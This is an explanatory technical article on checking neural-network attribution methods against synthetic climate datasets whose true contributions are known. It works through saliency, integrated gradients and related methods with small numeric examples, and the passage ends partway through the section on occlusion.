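# Testing neural attribution methods on synthetic climate data with known answers

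## What an attribution map claims and why it needs a known answer

An attribution map shows how much each part of an input raised or lowered one particular prediction of a neural network. In weather and climate research the input is usually a grid of values, such as sea-surface temperatures, so the result can be drawn on a map of the globe, with regions that raised the prediction in red and regions that lowered it in blue. Computer scientists have proposed many methods for making these maps, but the methods often disagree, and for real data nobody has the correct map to compare them with. Since 2021 researchers have therefore tested the methods on artificial climate data made from a formula they chose, which lets them work out the correct map beforehand.

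### The network as a function

For this purpose, a neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its input might be sea-surface temperature anomalies, which are how many degrees each patch of ocean is above or below its usual temperature for the season. On a coarse global grid, there are a few hundred of these values. The network's output is either one number, such as the coming season's rainfall in some region, or a score for each of a few classes, such as "El Niño year" and "La Niña year". Training adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with the examples in the training data. The trained network is in effect a formula, but it is far too long for anyone to read.

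The function consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, and applies a fixed rule to the total. The usual rule in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink, and a network of these units is also made of straight pieces. Near any given input, the network behaves like a linear function, but its slopes change when the input moves far enough to switch a unit on or off.

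Attribution methods are post hoc, meaning a scientist applies them to a trained network without changing it. They are also local, because they explain a single prediction made from one month's map, whereas a global explanation would describe the network's behavior over the whole dataset. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, contrast this with linear regression, which needs no extra method because anyone can inspect the coefficients.

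### Sensitivity and attribution

Suppose a network has learned the function y = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are temperature anomalies in two patches of ocean, in degrees, and y is a rainfall anomaly in millimetres per day. This month x₁ is 0.1 and x₂ is 2, so the network predicts 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. Which patch matters more?

Which patch matters more depends on whether we mean sensitivity or attribution. Sensitivity is the slope of the output with respect to each input. One more degree would add 3 millimetres a day in the first patch and only 0.5 in the second, so the output is much more sensitive to the first. Attribution is the share of the output that each input supplies. The first patch is hardly warmer than usual, so it supplies only 0.3 of the 1.3 millimetres, while the second supplies 1.0. The units also differ, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Investigating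 the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. Sensitivity is in millimetres per degree and attribution is in millimetres. They regard the two as equally valuable, provided nobody mistakes one for the other.

In a network with kinks, the slope for an input can be zero even when that input causes the whole change in output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-unit example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x deserves all the credit because it is the only input. But the function is flat above x = 1, so the slope at x = 2 is zero and a map of slopes would give x no credit.

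The shares of 0.3 and 1.0 assume a comparison with an ocean where both anomalies are zero. This reference input is called the baseline. For a linear function, *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) gives the share of input i as wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ), where wᵢ is the input's weight and x̂ᵢ is its baseline value. If the scientist instead wants to know why the prediction differs from last month's, when x₁ was 0 and x₂ was 1.8, then last month's values become the baseline. The first patch still gets 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, but the second now gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the order of importance reverses even though the network is the same.

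With either baseline, the attributions sum to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline, a property called completeness. The shares add up to 1.3 in the first case and to 0.4 in the second, which is 1.3 minus last month's prediction of 0.9.

Even a simple example of attribution can depend on an unstated baseline. To distinguish sensitivity from attribution, Mamalakis and colleagues use the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point where both inputs are zero and the output is 1. The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but the contributions are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, because sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1. These contributions are measured from an output of zero, which the function reaches at, for instance, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = π/2. If the baseline were instead two zero inputs, it would be the same point as the input, and there would be nothing to attribute.

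So a scientist who publishes an attribution map with a dark red eastern Pacific makes a fairly exact claim about how much those cells contributed to the amount by which the network's prediction exceeds its prediction at the baseline. The map doesn't show whether the real Pacific drives the rain, and a correct map of a bad network would tell a climate scientist little about the climate.

### What climate scientists want from the maps

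The review *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) observes that in climate physics, understanding often matters more than predictive performance. A forecast score alone cannot provide that understanding. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn (2020) worked on a network that estimates radar images from satellite data. In *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications*, they write that interpreting a network can help meteorologists find and remove its failure modes, decide how far to trust it, replace it with something simpler, and perhaps learn new physics.

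A high score isn't enough reason to trust a network, because the network may be exploiting a regularity that has no physical basis and may not hold next year. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, succeeded in a similar way by reading the body language of the people who questioned him. If the attribution map for a rainfall forecast is red over a region with no plausible link to the rain, the network's builders have a reason to re-examine it.

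Researchers have already run such checks on full-scale weather models, at least for sensitivity. Higgs and colleagues describe one for the storm Xynthia, in which Baño-Medina and colleagues compared the sensitivities of an AI weather model with those of a conventional physics-based model. Baño-Medina's team found the same narrow filament of moisture behind the storm's intensification in both models. Tian and colleagues ran a similar comparison on GraphCast, another AI weather model, and found that its sensitivities to moisture were about ten times too large. Both comparisons were possible because forecasters have computed the sensitivities of physics-based models for decades, but attributions have no such established reference.

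Sometimes researchers train a network only to get its attribution map. In the baseline study, Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to estimate, from one simulated year's temperature map, the global temperature averaged over a large set of simulations. They already had that average. They wanted to learn which regions carry the signal of outside influences, such as greenhouse gases, through the noise of natural variability, so a wrong attribution map would be a wrong scientific result.

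### Judging a map by eye

Scientists have commonly assessed attribution maps by eye. They train a network on a problem with well-understood physics, such as telling El Niño years from La Niña years, and check whether the map highlights the regions that textbooks would predict. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) object in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* that this tests the map against the scientist's expectations rather than against the network. Their example is a map that highlights the ears in a photograph of a cat. The map makes sense to a person, but that doesn't prove the network relied on the ears.

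Judging an attribution map by whether it looks physically reasonable can mislead in two ways. A faulty method can produce a reasonable map of a network that relies on a physically meaningless cue, so the error goes unnoticed. Or a sound method can produce a strange map because the network really does use a strange cue, and a scientist may discard the map that would have exposed it. Experts also differ over what looks reasonable, and with several methods and thousands of samples to choose from, they can easily end up showing a map that fits their expectations.

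Judging attribution maps by eye can be badly misleading, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed for image recognition in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compared maps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any access to the network, and some of the pairs looked strikingly alike. They then took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, which destroys what it had learned. For two methods that multiply slopes by the input, the bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the map after several layers had been randomised, although the signs of the map's values were scrambled almost at once.

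Multiplying anything by a picture of a bird tends to produce something that looks like a bird. Similarly, a temperature field during El Niño has a warm tongue along the equatorial Pacific, and an attribution map made by multiplying by this field could well inherit that tongue, regardless of how the network uses it. The map would then look physically plausible to a climatologist.

Some methods passed, including the plain gradient map, which changed when the network's weights changed. But passing this check shows only that a map depends on the network, not that the map is correct.

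### Deleting the highlighted inputs

Deletion is a less subjective test. The researcher removes inputs a few at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest. If the prediction collapses quickly, the network depended on those inputs. In insertion, the researcher instead starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked inputs first.

This test does at least involve the network, but it only ranks methods against each other. Mamalakis and colleagues note in the benchmark paper that the method with the steepest drop may still be far from the steepest possible drop, which is unknown.

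A deeper difficulty is that a network needs a value for every input. "Removing" a grid cell therefore means putting another value there, and the choice of value determines which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear functions. Setting input i to zero changes the output by −wᵢxᵢ, so the test favours methods that measure attribution, ranking inputs by wᵢxᵢ. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever xᵢ was, so the test favours methods that measure sensitivity, ranking inputs by the weights alone. In the rainfall example, zeros would favour the map that ranks the second patch first, and noise would favour the map that ranks the first patch first.

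In tests of more than fifteen methods on a real image classifier, Picard and colleagues found that the deletion ranking changed with the filler. The insertion ranking was steadier, but this was because 80% of the score built up while the images were still unlike anything in the training data. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that the rankings from deletion, insertion and two related scores do not usually agree, and that a deliberately wrong map, Fake-CAM, can beat leading methods on such scores.

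This problem is worse for climate fields. The ocean and atmosphere are continuous and obey physical balances, so their values vary together, and Higgs and colleagues argue that one generally cannot alter them one by one without leaving the range of physically possible states. For example, setting a block of the Pacific to zero in the middle of an El Niño gives the network an ocean state that has never existed. If the prediction then changes, we can't tell whether the block was important or the input was just unrealistic.

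In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues also found that almost every empirical test they could think of mixed up artefacts of the altered data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any decent method ought to have, such as completeness. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of the methods, several different sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, though each set fixes in advance the class of methods considered and the path from baseline to input. Axioms rule out some bad methods but are much less help in judging a given map. Completeness, for example, would permit a map that assigns the entire prediction to a single cell off Greenland and nothing to the rest of the globe.

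### A problem with a known answer

Mamalakis and two colleagues at Colorado State University proposed testing attribution methods on synthetic data instead of real data, in a 2021 preprint that was published in *Environmental Data Science* in 2022. They generated artificial temperature fields that resemble observed ones and computed an output from them with a known nonlinear function, a sum with one term per grid cell. Because the function is a sum, each cell's true contribution against a baseline of zero is the value of its own term. Researchers can then train a network on these data, apply an attribution method to it, and compare the method's map with the true one.

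Computer scientists built similar benchmarks around the same time, as Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge in their study of convolutional networks. The Colorado State group added a version for geoscience, where the usual task is to predict a quantity rather than name an object. In 2026, Higgs and colleagues still called the lack of a ground truth a central obstacle.

One weakness of the approach is that the true map belongs to the invented function, while the method explains the network, which never learns the function perfectly. When the method's map differs from the true map, the method may be wrong, or it may have accurately described a network that learned something else. The group therefore generated a million samples, far more than any real climate record contains, so that the network would come very close to the function.

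With a known answer, researchers can measure how close each attribution method comes to the truth, find out why some fall short, and see how much of a disagreement between two methods comes only from using different baselines. Some difficulties remain. Neighbouring patches of ocean warm and cool together, so a network may predict well with a function very different from the one that generated the data. Inputs in the real atmosphere also act jointly, so it is unclear what one cell's "true contribution" means or whether it has a single value. Real forecasts also have no true map to check against, which leaves open how far results from synthetic data apply to them.

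## Building a dataset whose true contributions are known

The Colorado State group has built two synthetic datasets for testing attribution methods. The first imitates a seasonal forecast. Its input is a global map of sea-surface temperature anomalies, and its output is a single number, which could stand for a region's rainfall some months later. The group made the second for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It consists of pictures of circular and square frames. Each dataset comes with a rule that gives each input's true contribution, but the first dataset's rule is much cleaner.

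### Drawing a million artificial oceans

The spatial patterns in the first dataset come from COBE-SST 2, a reconstruction of past sea-surface temperatures by Hirahara, Ishii and Fukuda. They combined measurements taken at sea with sea-ice observations and satellite data. According to NOAA's *COBE SST2 and Sea-Ice*, the monthly averages begin in 1850 and cover the globe on a one-degree grid. Mamalakis and colleagues used a coarser 10° by 10° grid, which has 648 cells. The inputs are the 458 cells that have a sea-surface temperature.

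The group used the monthly observations only to estimate a correlation matrix, and none of them appear in the dataset itself. The matrix is a 458-by-458 table of how closely each pair of cells warms and cools together. Neighbouring cells are usually highly correlated. Some distant cells are too, because events such as El Niño change temperatures in several oceans at once.

The group then drew a million artificial maps from a multivariate normal distribution with this matrix. In such a distribution, each cell's anomaly follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the matrix determines how the cells vary together. For just two cells with a correlation of 0.8, you could draw two independent numbers z₁ and z₂ from a standard bell curve and set x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂. Both cells then have a variance of 1 (since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1), and their correlation is 0.8. For 458 cells, a computer does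 the same with many more coefficients, which it calculates from the matrix.

The resulting maps have broad warm and cold patches like those in observed anomalies. Drawing every cell independently, which the group mentions as an option for anyone who wants no spatial dependence, would instead make each map a speckle of unrelated values. Climate scientists would learn little from a test on such maps, since real temperature fields are smooth.

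Researchers can also generate as many artificial maps as they want. Observations from 1850 to 2015 provide only about 2,000 monthly maps, and collecting a million would take about 83,000 years.

The artificial ocean is simpler than the real one in three ways. First, the group used correlations and left out the size of local temperature swings, so every cell has the same variance, and a calm stretch of ocean varies as much as the eastern Pacific. Anomalies are therefore measured in standard deviations, not degrees. Second, each map is independent of the one before it, so anomalies don't tend to persist from month to month. Third, the distribution is symmetric, so any artificial El Niño is as likely as its exact mirror-image La Niña.

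### Choosing the function

Each map now needs an output. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that in theory any function would do, but a useful one has to meet two conditions. They must be able to derive each cell's contribution exactly, and the function must be nonlinear, as most relationships in geoscience are. The simplest choice that meets both is an additively separable function, a sum in which each term depends on one input only:

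F(X) = C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂) + … + C₄₅₈(X₄₅₈)

Here Xᵢ is the anomaly in cell i, and Cᵢ is that cell's local function.

This form determines each cell's contribution. Suppose we change one cell from its baseline value x̂ᵢ to its actual value xᵢ and leave the others alone. Only one term of the sum changes, so the output changes by Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(x̂ᵢ), whatever values the other 457 cells have. The order in which we change the cells therefore doesn't matter. Once we have changed all of them, the individual changes add up to F(x) − F(x̂), so the contributions satisfy completeness. If the function contained a product such as X₁X₂, the order would matter. The group accepts that a plain sum may not represent more complex physical problems.

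The group also required Cᵢ(0) = 0 for every cell. With a baseline of zero everywhere, the second term of the difference is then zero, so the true contribution of cell i is just Cᵢ(xᵢ). The requirement also makes physical sense, because an ocean at its usual temperature for the season produces an output of zero, which we can read as the region's usual rainfall.

Mamalakis and colleagues made each cell's local function piecewise linear, with straight segments joined at five break points. The simplest piecewise linear function of this kind is a ReLU, which has one break point. With enough break points, such a function can follow a curve of almost any shape. If the local functions were all straight lines, the whole function would be an ordinary linear regression, and nobody would need a neural network to learn it. Sine curves or squares would work, but they would commit the dataset to one particular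 kind of nonlinearity.

They placed the break points by drawing probability levels at random and taking the matching quantiles of the cell's values. A level of 0.9, for instance, puts a break point at the anomaly that 90% of the samples fall below, about 1.3 standard deviations. This keeps the bends where there are data to learn them from. One of the five break points is always at zero, so a cell can respond differently to warming and cooling.

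Five break points make six segments, each with its own slope. The group drew the slopes as six global maps, one per segment, from the same multivariate normal distribution as the temperatures, so neighbouring cells have similar slopes and similar local functions. On the map for the warmest segment, for example, the slopes are positive over most of the northern Pacific and the Indian Ocean and negative over the eastern tropical Pacific. If the group had drawn the slopes independently, two adjoining patches of warm water could easily have had opposite effects on the rainfall, and the true attribution map would have been speckled even though the temperature map was smooth.

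Because the slopes are random, some cells get a nearly straight local function. The group found in simulations that this becomes less likely with more break points.

The bends matter most for El Niño and La Niña, because rainfall outside the tropics doesn't respond to the two phases in equal and opposite ways, as it would in a linear system. A function that bends at zero can reproduce this kind of asymmetry. Mamalakis and colleagues also averaged the temperature maps behind the most extreme outputs, and found a pattern like La Niña for the highest 10% and one like El Niño for the lowest 10%. The most extreme outputs therefore come from the kind of ocean pattern that climate scientists usually study, although the function doesn't model any real region, since its slopes are random numbers.

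### One grid cell in numbers

Suppose one cell has break points at −1.2, −0.4, 0, 0.7 and 1.5 standard deviations and these slopes. The numbers are invented but follow the group's procedure.

| Anomaly in the cell | Slope of the local function |
|---|---|
| below −1.2 | 0.5 |
| −1.2 to −0.4 | 0.1 |
| −0.4 to 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 to 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.4 |
| above 1.5 | −0.5 |

We find the cell's true contribution by starting at zero, where the function is zero, and adding slope times distance for each segment up to the anomaly. For an anomaly of +1, the first 0.7 has a slope of 0.8 and the remaining 0.3 has a slope of 0.4, so the contribution is 0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68. For an anomaly of −1, we subtract instead. The first 0.4 has a slope of 0.3 and the remaining 0.6 has a slope of 0.1, so the contribution is −(0.4 × 0.3) − (0.6 × 0.1) = −0.18. Warming in this cell therefore has a much larger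 effect than the same amount of cooling.

At an anomaly of +2 the contribution is 0.56 + 0.32 − 0.25 = 0.63. The slope there is −0.5, so a little more warming would lower the output, even though the existing warmth has raised it. Sensitivity and attribution have opposite signs in this cell, so a map of slopes would show it in blue, while the true attribution map shows it in red.

The value of 0.63 holds only for a baseline of zero. If the baseline is an earlier month when this cell was at +1, the contribution is 0.63 − 0.68 = −0.05. The published true map is therefore a valid reference only for attribution maps that also use a baseline of zero.

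The same local function can also be written with ReLUs:

C(x) = 0.8·ReLU(x) − 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.7) − 0.9·ReLU(x − 1.5) − 0.3·ReLU(−x) + 0.2·ReLU(−0.4 − x) − 0.4·ReLU(−1.2 − x)

Each coefficient on the warm side is the change of slope at one break point, and the cool side mirrors this. At x = 2 the first three terms give 1.6 − 0.52 − 0.45 = 0.63, as before, and the others are zero. So six ReLU units can reproduce one cell exactly, and a single layer of 2,748 units could reproduce the whole function. A ReLU network therefore suits this dataset well, perhaps better than it would suit a real climate relationship with smooth curves.

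### Circles, squares and a looser kind of sum

The first dataset suits a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer receives every number from the layer before, but many networks in geoscience are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small window of weights at every position in an image, so it can detect a shape anywhere in it. This is useful for finding clouds or weather fronts in satellite images. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, designed their second dataset as a very simple version of such a task.

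Each input is an image of 65 by 65 pixels, 4,225 in all. Pixels in a frame have the value 1, and background pixels have the value 0. Each frame is either circular or square. The frames vary randomly in number, size and position, and they never overlap. An image belongs to class 1 if the circular frames cover more pixels in total and to class 2 if the square frames do.

To derive the true contributions, the group gave each pixel a term Cᵢ:

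- +1 if the pixel belongs to a square frame
- −1 if it belongs to a circular frame
- 0 if it belongs to the background

The sum of these terms, Y, is the total area of the squares minus the total area of the circles, and its sign gives the class. In one of the group's test images, two square frames together cover 270 pixels and one circular frame covers 180, so Y is +90 and the image belongs to class 2. In another, the squares cover 255 pixels and the circular frame covers 342, so Y is −87 and the image belongs to class 1. The group lists the second image among those that are hard to judge by eye.

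The +1 and −1 are contributions to the class 2 score. In the first image, every pixel of the squares raised that score and every pixel of the circle lowered it, so the network should have been more certain without the circle. For the class 1 score, all the signs flip. The baseline is a blank image, which has no frames and a Y of zero.

Mamalakis and colleagues describe this task as another additively separable function, but it is one only in a loose sense. In the temperature dataset, Cᵢ depends only on the anomaly in cell i. Here, a pixel with the value 1 can contribute +1 or −1, depending on whether the pixels around it form a square or a circle. We could write its term as xᵢ·sᵢ, where xᵢ is the pixel's value and sᵢ is a sign that depends on its neighbours. The group acknowledges this dependence and gives it as the reason a convolutional network suits the task.

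The task is additive at the level of whole frames. Erasing a square frame of 100 pixels lowers Y by 100, whatever else is in the image. Dividing those 100 points equally among the frame's pixels is a sensible convention, since each pixel adds one unit of area, but the task doesn't require it. Erasing half of the frame's pixels may leave a shape that is neither a square nor a circle, and the rule has no value for such a shape. A method that concentrated its attribution on the corners of the squares would score poorly against this equal division, although corners are a reasonable clue for telling a square from a circle.

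In return, the dataset makes sign errors easy to see. When an image contains both kinds of frame, its true map has positive and negative regions with sharp borders, so anyone can see at a glance whether a method has separated the evidence for the prediction from the evidence against it.

### How closely the network must fit

Because an attribution method explains the trained network, usually written F̂, and not the formula F, the gap between its map and the published truth has two parts:

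method's map − true map of F = (method's map − true map of F̂) + (true map of F̂ − true map of F)

The first bracket is the error of the attribution method, which the researcher wants to measure. The second comes from imperfect training. The researcher can calculate only their total, because nobody knows the true map of F̂. Training the network very well should make the second bracket small, and both of the group's networks, from 2021 and 2022, fit their data very closely.

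For the temperature data, Mamalakis and colleagues used a fully connected network with six hidden layers of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 16 ReLU units, followed by a single output unit without a ReLU. The network has roughly 410,000 adjustable constants to fit a formula with 2,748 slopes. They trained it on 900,000 samples to minimise the average squared error and tested it on the other 100,000. They claimed only that the design was accurate enough, not that it was the best.

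The network reached an R² of just over 99% on the test samples. R² is the share of the output's variance that a model's predictions account for, so at 99% the typical error is about a tenth of the output's standard deviation. A linear regression trained for comparison reached only 65%. The difference shows that the local functions are nonlinear enough for the dataset to test whether attribution methods can cope with nonlinearity.

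The linear model also shows how a poor fit affects the test. Its attributions are exact, because each input's share is its weight times its value, so the first bracket is zero. Yet its maps had an average pattern correlation of only about 0.55 with the true ones, and all of that shortfall comes from the second bracket. If the group had tested an attribution method on a model like this without noticing how badly it fit, they would have blamed a good method for the model's error.

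An R² of 99% is an average, so the fit can be worse for particular samples. For one of the test maps that the group shows in detail, the true output is 0.0660 and the network predicts 0.0802, an error of more than 20%. For another, the true output is −0.1474 and the network predicts −0.1383, an error of about 6%. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) recognise that a poor prediction for a sample may explain some of the mismatch between its maps, so they report the whole distribution of scores over many samples as well as the averages.

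R² measures only how well the network predicts the sum of the contributions, while the test is about the individual contributions. Suppose two neighbouring cells have identical anomalies in every sample. The formula might give each a slope of 1, but a network that gave one a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0 would make the same predictions. The formula's map of contributions would then be wrong for this network at both cells, even though R² was perfect. Real neighbours are never quite identical, so with enough data a network can tell them apart. Krell and colleagues nevertheless call the close match between network and formula the critical assumption of the approach, and they made further datasets with stronger correlations to break it.

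In the 2021 preprint, Mamalakis and colleagues wrote that a million samples would ensure that any discrepancy came from the attribution method and not from poor training. In the version published in 2022, they wrote that some discrepancy would always remain, because the network is never identical to the formula. The later wording is safer. A pattern correlation below 1 with the published truth doesn't by itself prove that a method is at fault. Comparisons between methods are more reliable, because all the methods explain the same network and so share the second bracket.

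The network for the circles and squares has three convolutional layers, each followed by a max-pooling layer, which shrinks the image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Three fully connected layers follow. The last has two output units, one per class, and a softmax function turns their scores into probabilities. Mamalakis and colleagues trained this network on 450,000 images and tested it on 50,000. It classified slightly more than 99% of the test images correctly.

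The image network's 99% accuracy is a weaker guarantee than an R² of 99%. The temperature network had to learn the output value, whereas the image network had to learn only which class had the larger area. A network could classify every image correctly without calculating the difference in area, for example if its score hardly rose once the squares clearly covered more area. So 99% accuracy is stronger evidence for the signs in the true map than for all the contributions being equal in size.

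When Krell and colleagues rebuilt the temperature benchmark, they trained networks on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million samples, and the fit improved with more samples. A network trained on a few thousand months of real data could easily have learned a relationship further from the true one. If so, an attribution method that did well on the benchmark would accurately map what the network had learned, including its errors.

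### The public data and code

The temperature data are free to download as the *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset*. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) first released them through Radiant MLHub, a library of training data. The data are now on a successor site, Source Cooperative, as a single 9.67-gigabyte file (Colorado State University, 2024). The CC BY 4.0 licence allows anyone to reuse them with credit. According to Colorado State University's documentation, the file contains four variables.

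| Variable | Dimensions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SSTrand | 18 × 36 × 1,000,000 | the artificial temperature maps |
| y | 1,000,000 | the output for each map |
| Cnt | 18 × 36 × 1,000,000 | the true contribution of each cell, for a baseline of zero |
| W | 18 × 36 × 6 | the six slopes of each cell's local function |

The file contains no trained network, so each user has to train one to a near-perfect fit before comparing its attribution maps with Cnt.

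The four variables don't include the break points, but anyone can recover them by plotting a cell's million values in Cnt against its values in SSTrand, which traces out the cell's local function. The same plot gives the true contributions for a different baseline, which are the cell's original contributions minus the function's value at the new baseline, as in the worked example above.

Mamalakis and colleagues also published the code for both studies. The code for the circles and squares generates the images, trains the convolutional network and produces the attribution maps. Evan Krell's later code collection, *Geoscience Attribution Benchmarks*, includes a new implementation of the temperature benchmark. In the 2025 study, Krell and colleagues used a slightly different grid of 18 by 32 cells, with 460 ocean cells. The collection also has tools for making new benchmarks from any covariance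 matrix, the table that defines a multivariate normal distribution. This table records how much each variable varies and how much each pair varies together. A researcher who works with air pressure or soil moisture can estimate the matrix from their own data and generate a dataset with the spatial patterns of that variable.

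## Computing the maps: saliency, integrated gradients, LRP and SHAP

Tests on the synthetic climate data repeatedly use about a dozen attribution methods. Most of them start from the gradient of the trained network's output with respect to its inputs, and they differ mainly in how they handle the network's nonlinearities. A network with two inputs and four ReLU units is enough to show these differences, and it is small enough to work out each method's map by hand.

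### A network with two inputs

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the temperature anomalies in two patches of ocean, and a network computes

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 3·ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₂)

The −1 in the second unit is a bias, a constant the unit adds to its weighted total before applying the ReLU. Biases let a network's output bend somewhere other than at zero. This month the anomalies are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so all four units are on.

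| Unit | Value | Weight in the output | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₁ − 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₂), first copy | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| ReLU(x₂), second copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 2 + 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. The function is additively separable and equals zero when both inputs are zero, so the true contributions against a zero baseline are 4 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. Training can easily leave a network with pairs of units that partly cancel, like the last two here, which someone writing the formula by hand would merge into −2·ReLU(x₂).

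An attribution method explains one number, and this network has only one output. A network that forecasts a whole field has thousands, so the scientist has to pick one grid cell or, as Higgs and colleagues describe, reduce the field to a single quantity such as a regional mean. For a classifier, the usual choice is the score of a class before the softmax turns it into a probability. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, show why with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂. If x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, x₁ gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, because the output cannot rise above 1. Before the sigmoid, an input of 100 contributes 100 in either case.

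### Saliency and SmoothGrad

Saliency is the slope of the trained network F̂ with respect to each input:

Rᵢ = ∂F̂/∂xᵢ, evaluated at the input x

Computing a saliency map takes two steps. A forward pass runs the input through the network to get the output, and a backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs, which gives the slopes for all the inputs at once. Every neural network framework already includes the backward pass because training uses it. The method has no settings, but some versions take the absolute value of the slopes, which discards their sign.

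At (2, 1), x₁ acts through two units with slopes of 1 and 2, and x₂ through two units with slopes of −3 and 1. The saliency map is therefore (3, −2). The second value equals the true contribution only because x₂ is 1.

SmoothGrad, from 2017, averages the slopes over m copies of the input with random noise added:

Rᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ ∂F̂/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x + eⱼ

Here eⱼ is the noise in copy j. The user chooses m and the size of the noise, and the method takes m times as much computation as saliency. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the signed average is exactly the slope of a blurred version of the network, so SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity. This no longer holds if the user averages absolute values instead.

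Mamalakis and colleagues drew the noise from a standard normal distribution, which makes it as large as a cell's entire natural variability in the temperature data. Noise of that size would change the example's map to about (2.66, −1.68), because the units switch off when x₁ falls below 1 or x₂ falls below zero. The noise sometimes pushes x₁ below 1, and it pushes x₂ below zero in 16% of the copies. With much smaller noise, the map would stay at (3, −2).

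### Input×Gradient and the missing bias

Input×Gradient turns a slope into an attribution by multiplying it by the input's value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F̂/∂xᵢ

It takes no more computation than saliency and has no settings. In the example it gives 2 × 3 = 6 for x₁ and 1 × (−2) = −2 for x₂, so the attribution of x₁ is 50% too large. The attributions also sum to 4, although the output is 2.

The bias accounts for the gap. While all four units are on, the network computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 2, where the final −2 is the second unit's bias of −1 times its weight of 2. Input×Gradient assigns the first two terms to the inputs and omits the constant, so completeness fails by exactly 2. This amounts to extending the linear piece around (2, 1) back to the origin, where it would give −2, although the network bends on the way and gives 0 there.

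In a ReLU network without biases, Input×Gradient attributions always sum to the prediction, because there is no constant term for them to omit. But doubling all the inputs to such a network doubles its output, so it can't reproduce a local function that bends at 0.7 or 1.5 standard deviations, like those in the temperature benchmark. A standard version of the Colorado State group's temperature network has about a thousand biases. FullGrad, a later method, makes the attributions sum to the prediction by adding the biases' contributions to the map, but it doesn't settle which grid cell should get them.

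Input×Gradient also gives an input of zero an attribution of zero, whatever the gradient there. This is correct if zero is the baseline, but it can make a map look cleaner than it should. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) made maps of this kind for a network that reads handwritten digits. The maps were crisp on clean images, partly because the background pixels were zero, and deteriorated as the team added noise.

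### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the slope at the input with the average slope on the way there from the baseline:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) · (1/m) Σⱼ ∂F̂/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x̂ + (j/m)(x − x̂), for j = 1 to m

The user chooses a baseline x̂ and a number of steps m. Integrated gradients then divides the straight line from x̂ to x into m equal steps and computes the slope of the network's output with respect to each input at every step. It averages the slopes for each input and multiplies that average by the input's change from x̂ to x.

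In the example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Over the first half, x₁ is below 1, so the second unit is off and the slope for x₁ is 1. Over the second half, the unit is on and the slope is 3. The average slope is 2, and multiplying it by x₁ = 2 gives 4, the true contribution. The slope for x₂ is −2 along the whole line, and multiplying it by x₂ = 1 gives −2. The bias no longer causes an error because it only determines where the second unit switches on, which the average takes into account.

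The attributions satisfy completeness for any network of this kind. On each short piece of the line, the output changes by the sum, over the inputs, of the slope times the change in that input. These changes add up to the total change from F̂(x̂) to F̂(x). The slope is undefined at a kink, but the line normally crosses a kink at a single point, which does not affect the average.

Using a finite number of steps introduces some error. With m = 1, the method evaluates only the endpoint, so it gives the same result as Input×Gradient, (6, −2). With m = 5, two of the five points lie before the bend and three after it, and the attribution to x₁ is 4.4. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives 20 to 300 steps as typical. The number of steps is easier to check than the choice of baseline, because with enough steps the sum of the map should be close to F̂(x) − F̂(x̂). In the example with m = 5, the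 sum is 2.4 and the difference is 2.

### Occlusion of one input

Occlusion measures how much the output changes when one input is set to the baseline, usually zero:

Rᵢ = F̂(x) − F̂(x with xᵢ set to zero)

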